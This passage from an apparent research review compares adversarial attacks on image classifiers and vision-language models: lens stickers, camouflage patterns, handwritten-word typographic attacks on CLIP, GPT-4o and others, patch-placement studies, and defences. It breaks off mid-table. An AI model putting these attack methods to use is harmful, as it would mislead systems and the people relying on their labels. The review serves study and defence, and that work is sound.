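The RP2 trials changed the classifier along with the object. *Adversarial camera stickers* avoids this by using a single ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 for a stop sign, a computer keyboard and a coffee mug. But the sticker goes on the camera lens, not on the object.

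The sticker is a transparent film with six small printed dots, each so close to the camera lens that it appears in the picture as a blurred, translucent spot. A pixel with value x becomes (1 − α)x + αγ, where γ is the dot's colour and α is its opacity, which fades towards the edge of the spot. To place a dot, the program tries 10 printable colours at every point of a 45-by-45 grid, or 20,250 options, and keeps the one that makes the target label most likely across many pictures of the chosen class. It repeats this for the other dots, then fine-tunes their positions. A sticker computed from pictures of many keyboards is meant to work on any keyboard. The spots take up the same share of the picture whether the camera is viewing a mug or a stop sign, which removes one of the differences that complicated the RP2 trials.

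The researchers filmed each object from various angles and distances and classified 1,000 frames per video. The target label appeared in 60.5% and 52.5% of frames for the stop sign, depending on the target, in 54.8% and 52.2% for the keyboard, and in 42.7% for the mug. The mug's lower rate could easily be due to its target, "candle", since changing only the target on the stop sign shifted the rate by eight points. The frames in each video also aren't independent, and each video shows a single object.

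The same paper's simulation on ImageNet pictures covers many examples of each class. For the "street sign" class, stickers aimed at 50 different targets cut accuracy from 64% to 18% and produced the target label 33% of the time. For 50 randomly chosen classes, each with a random target, accuracy fell from 74% to 42%, and the target label appeared 31% of the time. Under matched conditions, the attack produced the target label about as often for street signs as for the random classes, although accuracy fell further for the signs. The 50 classes aren't specifically household objects, but the result doesn't support the idea that signs are unusually easy to get misclassified as a chosen target.

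The simulation also shows that results from a single object can be misleading. Across many keyboards, the sticker produced "mouse" only 36% of the time, compared with 54.8% in the video of one keyboard. For street signs and "guitar pick", the rates were 34% in the simulation and 60.5% in the video. Printing usually weakens an attack, so the higher rates in the videos probably mean that the filmed objects or views were easier to attack than average.

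In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Duan, Ma and colleagues (2020) also used one type of network, VGG-19, for a street sign and other objects. Their patterns imitate natural styles such as stains, bark or a fashion logo. The method optimizes each pattern for the worst viewing condition it samples, whereas EOT averages over random conditions. They computed the patterns on one copy of VGG-19 and tested them on a separately trained copy, so the attacker knew the target model's design but not its weights.

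For the physical trials, the team printed the patterns on A3 or A4 paper and took 20 photographs from various angles and distances. A cartoon logo made the network label a jersey "Irish terrier", stains turned a street sign into a "barbershop", and a wood pattern on a tree became a "street sign". The paper shows successful photographs but gives no success rates, so we can't tell whether the jersey was easier to attack than the sign. On a computer, the team attacked 150 pictures of ashcans, backpacks, cannons, jerseys and mailboxes. They discarded the failures before studying how natural the results looked, which left 122 successes, or 81%. They raised the strength of each pattern step by step until it worked, so 81% is the success rate for an attacker who can keep trying.

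| Trial | Object | Position of the pattern | Classifier | Photographs or frames | Target label | Target label given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | Banana | Beside it | VGG16 | One before, one after, and a video | Toaster | No rate |
| Casper and colleagues | Nine everyday objects | Beside them | ResNet50 | 90 | Random classes | No rate; mean confidence 31.2% |
| Athalye and colleagues | Turtle | Whole surface | Inception-v3 | 100 | Rifle | 82% |
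| Athalye and colleagues | Baseball | Whole surface | Inception-v3 | 100 | Espresso | 59% |
| *Adversarial camera stickers* | Keyboard | Camera lens | ResNet-50 | 1,000 | Mouse | 54.8% |
| *Adversarial camera stickers* | Keyboard | Camera lens | ResNet-50 | 1,000 | Space bar | 52.2% |
| *Adversarial camera stickers* | Stop sign | Camera lens | ResNet-50 | 1,000 | Guitar pick | 60.5% |
| *Adversarial camera stickers* | Stop sign | Camera lens | ResNet-50 | 1,000 | Envelope | 52.5% |
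| *Adversarial camera stickers* | Coffee mug | Camera lens | ResNet-50 | 1,000 | Candle | 42.7% |
| Duan and colleagues | Jersey | On the object | VGG-19 | 20 | Irish terrier | No rate |
| Duan and colleagues | Street sign | On the object | VGG-19 | 20 | Barbershop | No rate |

### Trials from 2025 and 2026

All the trials in the table date from 2017 to 2021 and used networks designed in the mid-2010s. Few researchers seem to have tested newer classifiers on photographs of household objects since then. The closest to an exception is a trial by Dutta and Zhang, who printed their inconspicuous patches and tested them in photographs of different kinds of object from various viewpoints. They report an average success rate of 70%, although they hadn't adapted the patches for printing.

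Two other recent papers also lack photographed tests on household objects. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) reports a white-box success rate close to 80% against a classifier in a photographed trial, but only on road signs. *Vision Transformers* (2025) tests whether patches computed for older networks also fool transformers, a newer type of network, and leaves printed patches to future work.

Several recent physical trials use detectors, including *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025), which tested goods on shop shelves. Two of the detector papers include results relevant to stickers in general.

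*Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) reports tests of a printed patch, computed in simulation for one bottle, on that bottle and two others. The detector YOLOv5 classified the original bottle as a chair when it was photographed head-on from 40 cm, and as a television monitor from 50 cm at a slight angle. It still classified the other two, photographed from 54 cm, as bottles, with 41% and 81% confidence, though it drew the box around the object in the wrong place. There was only one photograph per condition, and the distance changed along with the bottle. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a sticker made for one mug will work on another.

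Printing can also weaken a patch. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025), patches applied on a computer cut detectors' average confidence from 0.97 to 0.66. The printed versions cut it only to 0.90, a drop less than a quarter as large. High success rates on a computer, like Dutta and Zhang's 99%, are therefore weak evidence that a printed patch would work in a photograph.

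### What the classifier answers without a patch

In *Unadversarial Examples*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) computed patches that help a classifier recognise an object. They pasted each patch at random positions and angles into pictures of the object's class. The calculation is nearly the same as for a hostile patch, but it minimises the loss for the true label instead of the attacker's chosen label.

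They printed one patch each for a toy racing car, a toy warplane, a coffee pot and an eggnog container, and taped it to the top of the object. Then they photographed each object in 18 poses, with and without the patch, and classified the pictures with ResNet-18. Accuracy rose from 22% to 83% for the racing car, from 22% to 44% for the eggnog, from 39% to 56% for the coffee pot and from 67% to 83% for the warplane. In photographs, that is 11 more correct answers for the car but only three more for the coffee pot. (A caption in the paper gives the bare car 27%, not 22%, a difference of about one photograph.)

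These results confirm that a small printed pattern can strongly affect how a general classifier labels a household object. The lack of a blank-patch control matters less here, because covering part of a toy car would normally make it harder to recognise. The trial also shows the limits of a printed patch. Even on a real coffee pot, the coffee-pot patch produced the label "coffee pot" in only 10 of 18 photographs, and a hostile sticker has the harder task of producing a label that doesn't match the object.

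Attack success rates can be misleading when the classifier often mislabels the object without a patch. ResNet-18 mislabelled the bare racing car in 14 of 18 poses, so a sticker that had no effect would have scored a 78% success rate if every wrong label counted as a success. The same sticker on a stop sign would have scored zero against LISA-CNN, which recognised every clean sign in the RP2 trials. Comparing the two rates would make household objects look far easier to attack than signs, even though the sticker had no effect on either.

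One correction is to measure how many correct answers the sticker removes. If accuracy is a without the sticker and b with it, the share of correct answers lost is:

$$\frac{a-b}{a}$$

In the lens-sticker simulation, the sticker reduced the model's accuracy on street signs from 64% to 18%, a relative drop of 72%. Its accuracy on keyboards fell from 85% to 48%, a relative drop of 44%.

Eykholt and colleagues used another correction, which excludes any view where the classifier mislabels the bare object. For the racing car, this would leave four photographs. Even if a sticker succeeded in all four, the exact 95% interval for its success rate would run from 40% to 100%. The four would also show the car in the poses that ResNet-18 classifies best, so we could learn little from them about a toy car lying on its side.

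Counting only the attacker's chosen label is the better safeguard against mistaking ordinary errors for successful attacks. Athalye and colleagues found that Inception-v3 gave their unaltered digital models the randomly chosen target label in about 0.01% of views, even though it labelled them correctly in only 68.8%. *Adversarial camera stickers* similarly notes that ordinary rotations and unusual cropping can fool a classifier, but don't repeatedly produce a particular label such as "guitar pick".

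Targeted success rates still depend somewhat on the classifier's initial confidence in the true label. For a sticker aimed at "phone" to work, "phone" has to outscore the true label, which should be easier when the true label starts at 30% than at 95%. Athalye and colleagues and Casper and colleagues both used objects that the classifier had recognised without the pattern, so their results apply to objects in views that it already handles well. None of these trials tested an adversarial sticker on an object that the classifier usually gets wrong anyway, such as the toy racing car.

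## Written words stuck on household objects

The adversarial patterns in the trials so far all came from a program with access to some model, but a handwritten word needs neither. Goh, Olah and colleagues showed this in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) with CLIP, an image-recognition model from OpenAI. When they stuck a note reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP labelled the apple "iPod". They called this a typographic attack, and OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* points out that, unlike the patch of Brown and colleagues, it takes only pen and paper.

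The note shows a readable word, which is the attacker's target label. The same note might also transfer across many objects and many models. Because notes are easy to make, researchers have photographed hundreds of household objects with them, far more than with computed stickers.

### How CLIP chooses a label

CLIP has no fixed list of classes. OpenAI trained it on 400 million pictures from the internet, each paired with text. Its image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding, and its text encoder turns a phrase into an embedding of the same length. Training adjusts both encoders so that a picture's embedding points in nearly the same direction as the embedding of its own text and away from the embeddings of other texts.

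A user can then sort pictures into any classes they like without training the model further, which is called zero-shot classification. They write a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a mug", and CLIP computes an embedding for each phrase and for the picture. The closest phrase gives the label. Azuma and Matsui (2023), in *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*, write the probability of class i as:

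$$p(y=i\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(\cos(w_i,x)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp\big(\cos(w_j,x)/\tau\big)}$$

Here x is the picture's embedding, wᵢ is the embedding of the phrase for class i, and n is the number of classes. The cosine measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction, with 1 for a perfect match. CLIP learns the temperature τ in training. The smaller τ is, the more a small difference in similarity matters.

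Suppose τ is 0.01 and the user offers three labels for a photograph of a mug. The invented similarities below illustrate what happens when someone writes "phone" on a note and sticks it to the mug.

| Label | Similarity, no note | Probability, no note | Similarity, with note | Probability, with note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | 0.27 | 99.2% | 0.25 | 4.7% |
| Kettle | 0.22 | 0.7% | 0.21 | 0.1% |
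| Phone | 0.20 | 0.1% | 0.28 | 95.2% |

The word on the note can change the label even though the picture still matches "a photo of a mug" almost as well as before. The note raises the similarity for "phone" by 0.08, which puts it 0.03 ahead of "mug" and makes "phone" e³, or about 20, times as likely.

In a digital example from *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, a picture of a meerkat with "iPod" written across it eight times scored 95.5% for "iPod" and 0.2% for "meerkat". Written words can also improve accuracy. *Pixels still beat text* reports that pasting the correct handwritten class name onto every test picture in CIFAR-10, a ten-class dataset, raised CLIP's accuracy from 87.37% to 100%.

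A high score for "phone" is not evidence that CLIP failed to detect the mug, because the list of labels has no entry for "a mug with a note that reads phone", and "phone" does describe part of the picture. But the result is just as wrong for anyone who relies on the label.

### Why writing affects the image embedding

Writing in photographs often names the thing beside it, as on packets, shopfronts and road signs. Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, suggest that this is why CLIP learns to confuse words with objects. To test the link, they rendered the names of ImageNet's 1,000 classes as plain text on a white background, then used only CLIP's image encoder to find the picture of a word closest to each photograph. The closest picture showed the right word for 10.58% of the photographs, compared with 0.1% by chance. The encoder therefore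 places a picture of the word "kettle" somewhat closer to kettles than to other objects, but this method is much less accurate than comparing photographs with phrases encoded by the text encoder.

CLIP also recognises meaningless spellings. Shown a picture of a random string of letters, it picked the matching string from 20,000 candidates about 62% of the time, compared with 76% for real words. Materzyńska and colleagues conclude that CLIP processes letters at least partly separately from meaning, and this separation makes some of the defences possible.

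Goh's co-author Chelsea Voss also confirmed the weakness with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal values, so it isn't limited to zero-shot classification. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), which studies word stickers and household robots, cites work that traces the effect to a few attention heads in the image encoder's later layers. Attention heads move information between parts of a picture, and these ones carry information about writing into the summary that CLIP compares with the labels.

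According to The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*, OpenAI blamed CLIP's vulnerability to typographic attacks on its joint training on images and text. *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models* (Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues, 2025) describes a broader problem in which models trained on large, lightly curated collections of web pictures learn chance links between concepts and unrelated visual signals. Typographic attacks exploit one kind of these links.

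If these explanations are right, a classifier such as Inception-v3, the model in the microwave and mug trials, should be much less vulnerable to written words, because it is trained on numbered classes and never processes their names as text. It could still learn to link a class with a word that often appears in that class's pictures, such as a brand name, but it has no general way to connect the letters of "phone" with phones.

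### Photographs of labelled objects

Four groups have published sets of photographs in which objects have notes with the wrong word stuck to them. Materzyńska and colleagues made 180 pictures using 20 objects and eight words, so each word appeared with many different objects. CLIP labelled only 49.4% of the pictures correctly. The 110 photographs in *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights* (2022), known as PAINT, are more varied because the photographers chose both the object and the word.

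Azuma and Matsui's set, RTA-100, has 1,000 photographs of 100 kinds of object. They stuck a tag naming another object from the set on each object, such as "pen" on a frisbee, and photographed it from 10 cm to 2 m away. They chose the lettering, tag colour and pen colour at random beforehand, which stops an unusually effective combination from dominating the results. The CLIP model they tested correctly labelled 47.2% of the photographs.

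None of these three sets reports a control with a blank note, so their accuracy figures don't by themselves separate the effect of the word from the difficulty of the photographs. *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) includes this control, which the microwave and mug trials lacked. Nine people with nine different phones took 1,162 photographs in homes, in shops and near roads, each showing an object with a handwritten note beside it. The team then made a second version of every photograph by covering the writing with the note's own colour, so the two versions differ only in whether the word is visible.

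All results in the table are for the same OpenAI model, CLIP ViT-B/32. The two teams may have tested it slightly differently, which could explain the small gaps between the last two columns.

| Set | Photographs | Kinds of object | Different words | Correct without the word | Correct with the word (Azuma and Matsui) | Correct with the word (Westerhoff and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
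| Materzyńska and colleagues | 180 | 20 | 8 | Not reported | 43.3% | Not reported |
| PAINT | 110 | 89 | 87 | Not reported | 50.0% | 52.7% |
| RTA-100 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | Not reported | 47.2% | 51.4% |
| SCAM | 1,162 | 660 | 206 | 96.5% | Not tested | 60.8% |

Given SCAM's 96.5%, the word probably also caused most of the errors in the other sets, since they show similar everyday objects. The lower accuracy on RTA-100 could mean a note works better on the object than beside it, but the two sets also differ in their objects, words and handwriting, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the note's position.

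Westerhoff and colleagues had each model choose between two labels for a photograph, the object's name and the written word, so guessing would score 50%. Eight of the nine OpenAI models they tested got at least 97% right without the word but only 32% to 40% with it, which means they chose the word more often than the object when it was present. The ninth, ViT-B/32, was the most resistant. Across 99 CLIP-type models from various developers, the word cut accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points.

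With only two labels to choose from, every error is also a targeted success. The attack is therefore easier than in the microwave trial, where "phone" had to outscore 999 other labels. With a longer list, a third label might outscore both the object and the word. SCAM's rates therefore aren't directly comparable to the 90% for the microwave or the 71% for the mug.

Most of SCAM's 1,162 photographs show different objects, whereas all 14 photographs of the mug showed the same one. SCAM's sample is also large enough that if a model's answer is the written word in 66% of the photographs, the sampling error is only about three percentage points either way. So there is much better evidence that a written word works on household objects in general than that a computed sticker does, though only for models of this type.

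### Note size, typed words and road signs

Westerhoff and colleagues found that accuracy, averaged over the 99 models, fell steadily as the note took up more of the picture. Brown and colleagues found the same for computed patches, but the reasons may differ. A larger note usually has larger letters, which stay more legible when the picture is shrunk to the model's input size.

The team also made a third version of each photograph by digitally typing the same word onto the blank note, and they conclude that typed words are a good substitute for handwritten ones. For CLIP-type models with more than 90% accuracy on the blank notes, typed words also caused errors in about 95% of the photographs where handwriting did, which supports using them to find vulnerable photographs. But typed words reduced accuracy more, by an average of 36 points across all 99 models, compared with 26 for handwriting.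 Tests that add text digitally may therefore overstate how well a handwritten note would work on these models.

SCAM's 660 object labels include both road signs ("stop sign", "no entry sign", "parking sign") and household objects ("microwave", "mug", "toaster"). Some of the written words are also road terms, such as "speed limit" and "no left turn". SCAM therefore allows something close to a comparison that wasn't possible with the RP2 trials, in which the same model is tested with the same kind of sticker on both kinds of object.

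Westerhoff and colleagues don't report accuracy by type of object. Readers could calculate it from the published photographs, but only about ten of the labels are road signs, and 437 of the 660 labels occur just once, so the sign group would probably be too small to reveal anything but a large difference. A stop sign is also unusual because it already has a word on it. A note reading "taxi" competes with the word "STOP" as well as with the sign's shape and colour, while on a plain mug it would be the only writing.

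### Models that resist the word

The 13 CLIP-type models trained on the least data were almost immune. Their accuracy with the word present was within two percentage points of their accuracy without it, and in some cases slightly higher. They were also worse at recognising the objects, getting 73% to 91% right when the notes were blank. The most likely explanation is that they had seen too few pictures to learn to recognise writing. That would support the idea that a classifier trained without text is largely safe from this attack, although Westerhoff and colleagues didn't test one.

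Training data matters even for more capable models. Ten versions of ViT-B/16 had the same design but different training data, and their accuracy with the word present ranged from 68% to 92%. One dataset's developers had used an OpenAI CLIP model to select the pictures that best matched their captions. The version trained on that selection scored 71%, compared with 89% for the version trained on the unfiltered collection. Westerhoff and colleagues think this kind of filtering passes on CLIP's weakness to written words. CLIP would rate a picture with its caption printed in it as a good match, so the filter may favour pictures that pair printed words with the objects they name.

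Model size made no noticeable difference among the CLIP-type models, but it seems to matter more in large vision-language models, which combine an image encoder with a language model and answer questions about a picture. Westerhoff and colleagues tested 12 of these, asking each to choose between the object and the written word. The table shows some of them, with the number of parameters in billions (B) where the model's name includes it.

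| Model | Correct with a blank note | Correct with the word |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.6, 7B | 97.50% | 58.43% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 13B | 98.88% | 58.00% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34B | 98.97% | 84.85% |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 97.24% | 58.05% |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 99.14% | 52.02% |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 97.42% | 81.67% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 90B | 98.88% | 71.01% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.40% | 84.68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.31% | 91.13% |
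| GPT-4o | 99.48% | 96.82% |

The LLaVA models all use the same OpenAI image encoder, which scored only 34% in the zero-shot test. The much better score of the 34B version suggests that a stronger language model can compensate for a weak encoder. But larger models didn't always do better. The 12B Gemma did worse than the 4B one, and Llama 3.2 Vision did worse than LLaVA 34B despite being more than twice as large.

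GPT-4o's result also weakens the objection that the task is unfair because both labels describe something in the picture. Given the same two options, it chose the written word in only about 37 of the 1,162 photographs, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so in about 103. Both models have since been superseded, so these figures from 2024 and 2025 don't show how the best current systems perform. The problem still existed in mid-2026, though. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) reports that several recent vision-language models answered questions about pictures substantially better under attack after the researchers modified their image encoders.

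### Defences

Westerhoff and colleagues tried the simplest defence, telling the model in the question not to be fooled by typographic attacks, but it made little difference. They also trained a small LLaVA model with a different image encoder. On its own, this encoder had lost only 25 points of accuracy to the written words, compared with 65 for the usual one. Inside LLaVA, it lost that advantage, and accuracy with the word present was 45%, compared with 55% for the original, though accuracy on the blank notes was also lower, at 90% rather than 97%. The team tried only one small language model and didn't tune the settings, so a more careful combination might do better.

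Other defences change how CLIP handles writing. Materzyńska and colleagues trained a "forget to spell" projection, a mathematical filter that removes the parts of an embedding most tied to spelling. It raised accuracy on their own photographs from 49.4% to 77.2%, although they trained it only on computer-generated text. When Azuma and Matsui tried it on RTA-100, accuracy rose less, from 47.2% to 57.6%. The filter also removed useful information, since average accuracy on ten ordinary datasets fell from 61.6% to 49.5%.

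*Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights* describes a gentler method, which retrains a copy of the image encoder on pictures with false words added, then blends the copy's weights with the original's. In Azuma and Matsui's tests, this method lowered accuracy on the ordinary datasets by only two points, but it reached just 53.6% on RTA-100.

Azuma and Matsui change the phrases and leave the model's weights as they are. Their Defense-Prefix is an artificial word placed before each class name. Its embedding is trained to make the phrase for "phone" match pictures of phones but not pictures of the word, while keeping CLIP's answers on ordinary pictures the same. In the worked example, an ideal prefix would bring the similarity for "phone" back down to about 0.20 and leave "mug" ahead. In practice, accuracy on RTA-100 rose to 58.0%, while accuracy on the ordinary datasets fell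 by less than one point.

More recent methods find and suppress the parts of the network that respond to writing. *Dyslexify* (2025) does this without retraining the model. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) uses a second network to split CLIP's internal values into separate features, then suppresses those linked to text. The latter raised accuracy on RTA-100 from 66% to 72%, about the same as Defense-Prefix in the same test (73%). Combining it with Defense-Prefix also gave 73%. On the photographs of Materzyńska and colleagues, the combination raised accuracy from 54% to 88%, so a defence that works well on 20 objects may help much less on 100.

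All of these methods reduce the influence of writing, but for some household objects the writing is the best clue. Two kitchen canisters may be identical except that one is labelled "salt" and the other "sugar". False labels wouldn't affect a model that ignored words, but the model couldn't tell these canisters apart.

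## Simulated patches on road-sign and object datasets

A photographed trial usually covers only a few objects, but researchers can digitally paste patches into thousands of pictures and run the same attack on separate datasets of road signs and other objects. The results so far depend heavily on where the patch goes. A patch fixed near one corner of the picture rarely fools a road-sign classifier, but the same attack nearly always succeeds when the patch can be placed elsewhere.

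### One attack on two datasets

Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020), in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, trained separate ResNet-20 networks on two datasets of 32-by-32-pixel images. GTSRB has 43 classes of German road signs. CIFAR10 has 10 classes (aeroplanes, cars, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks), none of which is a household object.

The attack computes a new 8-by-8-pixel patch, 6.25% of the image, for every picture. It looks for the colours δ and the position m that solve:

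$$\max_{m,\,\delta}\; L\big(f((1-m)\odot x+m\odot\delta;\,w),\;y\big)$$

Here x is the picture, y is its true label and f is the classifier, with weights w. The mask m is 1 under the patch and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, so the patch replaces the pixels beneath it. The loss L grows as the probability of the true label falls. The attack is untargeted because the formula includes no term for a particular wrong label.

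The program starts with random colours. At each step it computes the gradient of the loss and moves every colour value in the patch by the same small amount, up or down, whichever raises the loss. It then tries shifting the patch two pixels up, down, left and right, runs the classifier on each version, and keeps the shift that raises the loss most, if any does. A version that needs less computation tries only one random direction per step. The patch may not overlap the central 10 by 10 pixels, where Rao and colleagues assume the essential features lie.

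This search can get stuck, so they ran it 33 times on each picture, 30 times with 100 steps and three times with 1,000. In their robust test error, a picture counts as an error if any of the 33 runs succeeds.

They also used the attack to make networks more resistant. In adversarial training, half of each batch of training pictures carries patches computed against the network as it currently stands:

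$$\min_w\Big\{\mathbb{E}\big[\max_{m,\delta}L(f((1-m)\odot x+m\odot\delta;w),y)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[L(f(x;w),y)\big]\Big\}$$

The first term trains the network to label patched pictures correctly, and the second keeps it accurate on clean ones. For comparison, other networks were trained with randomly placed patches of random colours. The table gives the error rate for each kind of training.

| Training | Dataset | No patch | Fixed near a corner | Random positions | Four-direction search |
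|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | CIFAR10 | 9.7% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary | GTSRB | 2.7% | 12.5% | 95.4% | 98.8% |
| Random-colour patches | CIFAR10 | 9.1% | 94.5% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Random-colour patches | GTSRB | 2.0% | 6.7% | 69.2% | 79.9% |
| Adversarial, four-direction search | CIFAR10 | 8.8% | 27.9% | 39.6% | 45.1% |
| Adversarial, four-direction search | GTSRB | 2.7% | 3.3% | 7.4% | 10.6% |

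### Why the position matters

With ordinary training, the corner patch fooled the CIFAR10 network on almost every image but raised the error rate on road signs by only about 10 percentage points. Most of that difference disappeared with random patch positions.

One likely reason is that moving the patch changes how much of the sign it covers. Suppose a round sign is 26 pixels across and centred in the picture. The fixed patch starts three pixels from the top and left edges, so about half of it lies on the sign. If the patch slides along the top edge to the middle, 97% of it lies on the sign, even though it still avoids the central square. In sign pictures, a patch outside the centre is therefore often still on the sign.

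Coverage can't be the whole explanation, because the corner patch worked almost every time on CIFAR10. The sign and CIFAR10 networks may have learned to use the corners differently. In a tightly cropped sign picture, the corners show bits of street that don't help identify the sign, so a network can learn to ignore them. In CIFAR10, the surroundings often do help identify the object, since aeroplanes tend to appear against sky and ships on water. Rao and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

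Random placement also gives the attacker more chances. In the fixed-position attack, all 33 runs use the same spot, while in the random-position attack each run can use a different one and a single success is enough. If each run worked with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success would be:

$$1-(1-p)^{33}$$

This reaches 95% when p is only about 9%. Runs on the same picture aren't independent, and some signs are easier to attack than others, but the calculation shows that a patch could fail in most positions and still produce the 95.4% in the table. Rao and colleagues don't report the sign error for a single random position, which would be closer to what happens when someone puts up one sticker without testing it first.

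Training against a patch in one place gave little protection elsewhere. A sign network trained adversarially on the corner patch had an error rate of 3.0% when attacked there, but 85.6% when the patch could go to random positions. The network trained on random colours in random places did better, at 69.2%. Rao and colleagues take this to suggest that position may matter more than the patch's content for making a sign network robust.

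### Are signs harder to attack?

Rao and colleagues suggest that the lower error rates on GTSRB mean signs are harder to attack with patches. Several of their results fit this. A weak attack, with 10 steps and three runs at random positions, produced a 96.9% error rate on the ordinary CIFAR10 network. Training on random colours helped the sign network somewhat but barely helped the CIFAR10 network.

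The gap is widest after adversarial training, with 45.1% errors on CIFAR10 and 10.6% on GTSRB against the four-direction search. Training with the one-direction search, which takes less compute, lowered the sign error to 10.4%. When every training method had the same computing budget, a network trained on randomly placed patches, with 50 steps per patch instead of 25, made 35.7% errors on CIFAR10 against the same attack. Comparing the best result for each dataset reduces the gap from about 35 points to about 25.

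The networks' error rates without the attack differ too little to explain why the attack was more effective on CIFAR10. It reduced the number of correct answers by about 40% for the CIFAR10 network with the 45.1% error rate, but by only 8% for the best sign network. The number of classes doesn't explain the difference either, since the sign dataset has 43 classes and CIFAR10 has 10, which gives the sign networks more ways to be wrong.

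But these results could be due to how varied the classes are rather than anything special about signs. Every German stop sign has the same design, whereas the CIFAR10 class "dog" includes many breeds, poses and backgrounds. A network can probably learn a wider margin between fixed designs than between varied categories. If so, a classifier trained to recognise one particular model of microwave might be as hard to fool as a road-sign classifier, though a general classifier has to recognise microwaves of every make.

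For ordinary networks, the claim also depends on restricting the attacker. When the attacker can search for a good position for the patch, the networks misclassify 98.8% of sign pictures and 100% of CIFAR10 pictures. Both rates are too close to the maximum to show which dataset is harder.

These rates don't predict how a printed sticker would perform, because the program computes each patch for one exact picture, while a sticker has to work from many views. On CIFAR10, the patch may also land on sky or grass, where a sticker couldn't be attached. Rao and colleagues also tested universal patches on CIFAR10, each computed for one target class and kept in the same place on every picture. These patches produced error rates of 74.8% on the ordinary network and 9.1% on the adversarially trained one. They report no matching test on signs, so it is unclear whether the gap between the datasets would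 persist with a reusable patch.

### Patches on the part that the network uses

In *LaVAN*, Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018), by contrast, are not surprised that stickers on a stop sign can fool a road-sign classifier, because many road signs are just solid-coloured rectangles on a solid background and the stickers add more rectangles. Both views could be right if sign classifiers resist patches near the edge of the picture but not patches on a sign's main features.

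Liu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual-Sensitive GAN for Generating Adversarial Patches*, tested patches in the more damaging position. Their method, PS-GAN, uses Grad-CAM to find the region that contributes most to the classifier's answer and puts the patch there. A generator network turns an ordinary "seed" picture into a similar-looking patch meant to fool the classifier. The generator is trained against a second network, which is trained to detect doctored pictures. Each patch is 16 by 16 pixels on a 128-by-128 picture, or about 1.5% of the image.

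Liu and colleagues used 20 classes of sign from GTSRB, with hand-drawn scrawls as seeds. From ImageNet they took pictures of monkeys, dogs, cats and dining tables, with apples, oranges and baseballs as seeds. Accuracy fell from 89.5% to 12.5% on the signs and from 87.6% to 25.0% on the ImageNet pictures. Of the ImageNet subjects they chose, only dining tables are household objects, and they don't give results for each class.

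They also report accuracy with the unaltered seeds pasted in, a test similar to the blank-sticker control that the microwave and mug trials lacked. The scrawls lowered accuracy on signs by only four points, to 85.6%, but the fruit and baseballs lowered it by 20 points on ImageNet, to 67.6%. Much of the damage on ImageNet therefore came from covering an important region with any small picture. Adding the adversarial pattern lowered accuracy by another 73 points on signs, compared with 43 on ImageNet.

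Even so, this isn't firm evidence that signs are easier to attack, because the paper is inconsistent about which network labelled the ImageNet pictures. One table lists VY, a simpler network than VGG16, for both datasets, while the text gives VY for signs and VGG16 for ImageNet. When Liu and colleagues attacked VGG16 on signs, it kept 31.3% accuracy, more than the 25.0% on ImageNet. If the text is right, comparing VGG16's results on both datasets would reverse the ranking.

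With a looser requirement that a patch resemble its seed, accuracy fell to 1.5% on signs and 4.7% on ImageNet, compared with 4.7% and 6.3% for the patches of Brown and colleagues. As in the search by Rao and colleagues, a strong enough attack leaves hardly any measurable difference between signs and objects.

PS-GAN also worked on a real sign. Liu and colleagues printed four patches, stuck them on a "Speed Limit 20" sign and photographed it from 1 to 5 metres at angles of up to 30 degrees. Average accuracy fell from 86.7% to 17.2%. They didn't test the printed patches on any other object.

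### Flowers on signs and objects

Doan, Xue and colleagues (2021), in *TnT Attacks! Universal Naturalistic Adversarial Patches Against Deep Neural Network Systems*, attacked classifiers on CIFAR10, GTSRB, ImageNet and a set of faces with patches that look like flowers. They trained an image generator on 945 flower photographs to turn a list of 128 numbers into a flower, then adjusted the numbers until the flower fooled the classifier in many different pictures. The flowers covered 10% to 20% of the picture, usually in the lower right corner.

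The best published attack success rates, 90.12% on CIFAR10 and 95.75% on GTSRB, don't show which dataset is easier to attack. The CIFAR10 attack was targeted and counted only the label "car" as a success, while the GTSRB attack was untargeted and counted any wrong label. The same flower patch's untargeted rate on CIFAR10 could be higher than 95.75%.

The controls are easier to compare. Doan and colleagues pasted 256 randomly coloured patches, each covering about 20% of the picture, into the lower right corner, then did the same with 256 ordinary flowers. The error rate on signs rose from 3.23% to 20.73% with the coloured patches and to 18.71% with the flowers. On CIFAR10, it rose from 9.46% to 25.99% with the coloured patches and to 21.66% with the flowers.

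The next table reports all three studies' results as the share of correct answers that each patch removed. The classifiers and patch sizes differ between studies, so only the two figures within a row are comparable. Even that comparison is less certain in the PS-GAN rows, which may involve two different networks.

| Study | Patch | Position | Correct answers lost, signs | Correct answers lost, objects |
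|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues | Computed for each picture | Fixed near a corner | 10% | 100% (CIFAR10) |
| Rao and colleagues | Computed for each picture | Best found by search | 99% | 100% (CIFAR10) |
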